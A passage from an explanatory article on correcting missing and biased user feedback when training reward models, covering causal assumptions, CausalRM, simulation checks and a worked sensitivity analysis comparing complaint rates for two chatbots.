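In March 2026, many of the same researchers described a related method for clicks, copies and upvotes. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) addresses two faults in such feedback. Users sometimes press the wrong button, and they respond more often to answers they feel strongly about. To correct for wrong presses, the method models how the errors arise and adjusts the training objective to match what error-free labels would have given. To correct for uneven response rates, it weights each example by the inverse of the chance that a user would give feedback on that response. The researchers report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench.

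Because this chance belongs to the response, it may not capture differences between users who saw the same response. If satisfied users rate an answer 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time, a single weight for that answer leaves the imbalance in place. (An unrelated method with the same name, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tries to stop reward models from favouring long or sycophantic answers.)

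*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out what a developer has to assume before treating preference data as evidence of what makes an answer good. It borrows three conditions from research on cause and effect.

*Consistency* means that the recorded judgement is the one the user would give whenever they saw that answer. It fails if people press thumbs-down by accident.

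*Unconfoundedness* means that no unrecorded factor affects both which answers people see and how they judge them. Feedback from a public chatbot easily violates this, because users write their own prompts. Expert programmers may ask harder questions and also be stricter judges. A reward model could then learn to score technical answers low, even though the experts would have judged simple ones just as strictly.

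*Positivity* means that every kind of user has some chance of judging every kind of answer. If only lawyers ask about contracts, the data can't show what other people would think of the answers they get. Weighting also fails when a filter removes every complaint that contains a card number, because no such complaints are left to weight.

No two conversations are identical, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also state versions of these conditions for the underlying qualities of a text, such as its accuracy or tone. They recommend collecting some data under controlled conditions instead of relying only on what users provide. For example, a developer could assign prompts to people at random, which would separate the strictness of experts from the difficulty of their questions. But these people would be judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, and might care less whether the hotel bill was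 in the total.

### Testing whether the assumptions matter

A good fit to the observed ratings doesn't show that a correction's assumptions are right. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, one model assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate within a topic. Another allowed for a difference and started from a rough guess about its size. The two models predicted the observed ratings almost equally well, but the first model's estimate of true satisfaction was off by 26 percentage points and the second's by 8. Over 50 repetitions, the second model's 95% range was about 40 points wide and always included the truth. The first model's range was typically about 6 points wide and never included it, so a developer who chose the model with the more precise answer would have chosen the wrong one every time.

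Morandi and Viswanathan recommend testing a correction on simulated data where the truth is known. But the simulation has to include the kind of missing feedback the developer is worried about, and the tests of ImplicitRM seem to fall short of this.

The alternative is sensitivity analysis, in which the developer varies an assumption it can't check and sees whether the conclusion changes. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) does this for studies of medical and other treatments. It assumes that unmeasured variables can change the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a fixed factor, then calculates the range of treatment effects possible under that assumption. The larger the factor, the wider the range.

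The calculation can be very simple when a developer is choosing between two chatbots. Suppose the developer records 50 complaints per 1,000 responses for chatbot A and 40 per 1,000 for chatbot B. The developer thinks about half of the complaints about A arrive, but isn't sure the share is the same for B.

| Chance that a complaint about B arrives, relative to A | Estimated complaints about A | Estimated complaints about B | Better chatbot |
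|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 80 | B |
| 90% | 100 | 89 | B |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 60% | 100 | 133 | A |

The choice changes at 80%, which is 40 / 50. The assumption that half of A's complaints arrive doesn't change this threshold, because it affects both chatbots equally. The developer should vary the *difference* between the losses. *PUID* (2026) similarly criticizes a recommender method that trains against the worst error within a fixed limit, because it uses the same limit for every user and item. That limit is too strict where the records are detailed and too lenient where they are sparse.

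*Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) recommends summarising a study's robustness in one number of this kind, the smallest amount of hidden bias that could make the effect disappear. A threshold of 80% is fragile, since a filter that removed a slightly larger share of complaints about B would reverse the choice. If B had drawn only 10 complaints, the threshold would be 20%, and the developer could badly misjudge the filter and still choose correctly.

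The developer also needs some idea of which differences are realistic. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) notes that no direct test can detect a hidden factor, and compares a hypothetical one with the strongest factor in the recorded data. A developer could use its known losses for a similar comparison. If its audits show that the filter keeps 60% of complaints about crashes and 30% of complaints about flattery, the complaints about flattery are half as likely to survive. A relative chance of 50% is therefore plausible for two chatbots that fail in different ways, so a choice between them that changes at 80% isn't safe.

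The same test works for training, though it takes more computation. The developer can train the reward model several times, counting each surviving complaint about flattery twice, five times and ten times, and check whether the same version of the chatbot scores best each time. If different plausible weights favor different versions, the ratings don't contain enough information to choose between them, whichever correction the developer uses. In that case, an audit of the complaints about flattery would be more useful than a better correction formula.
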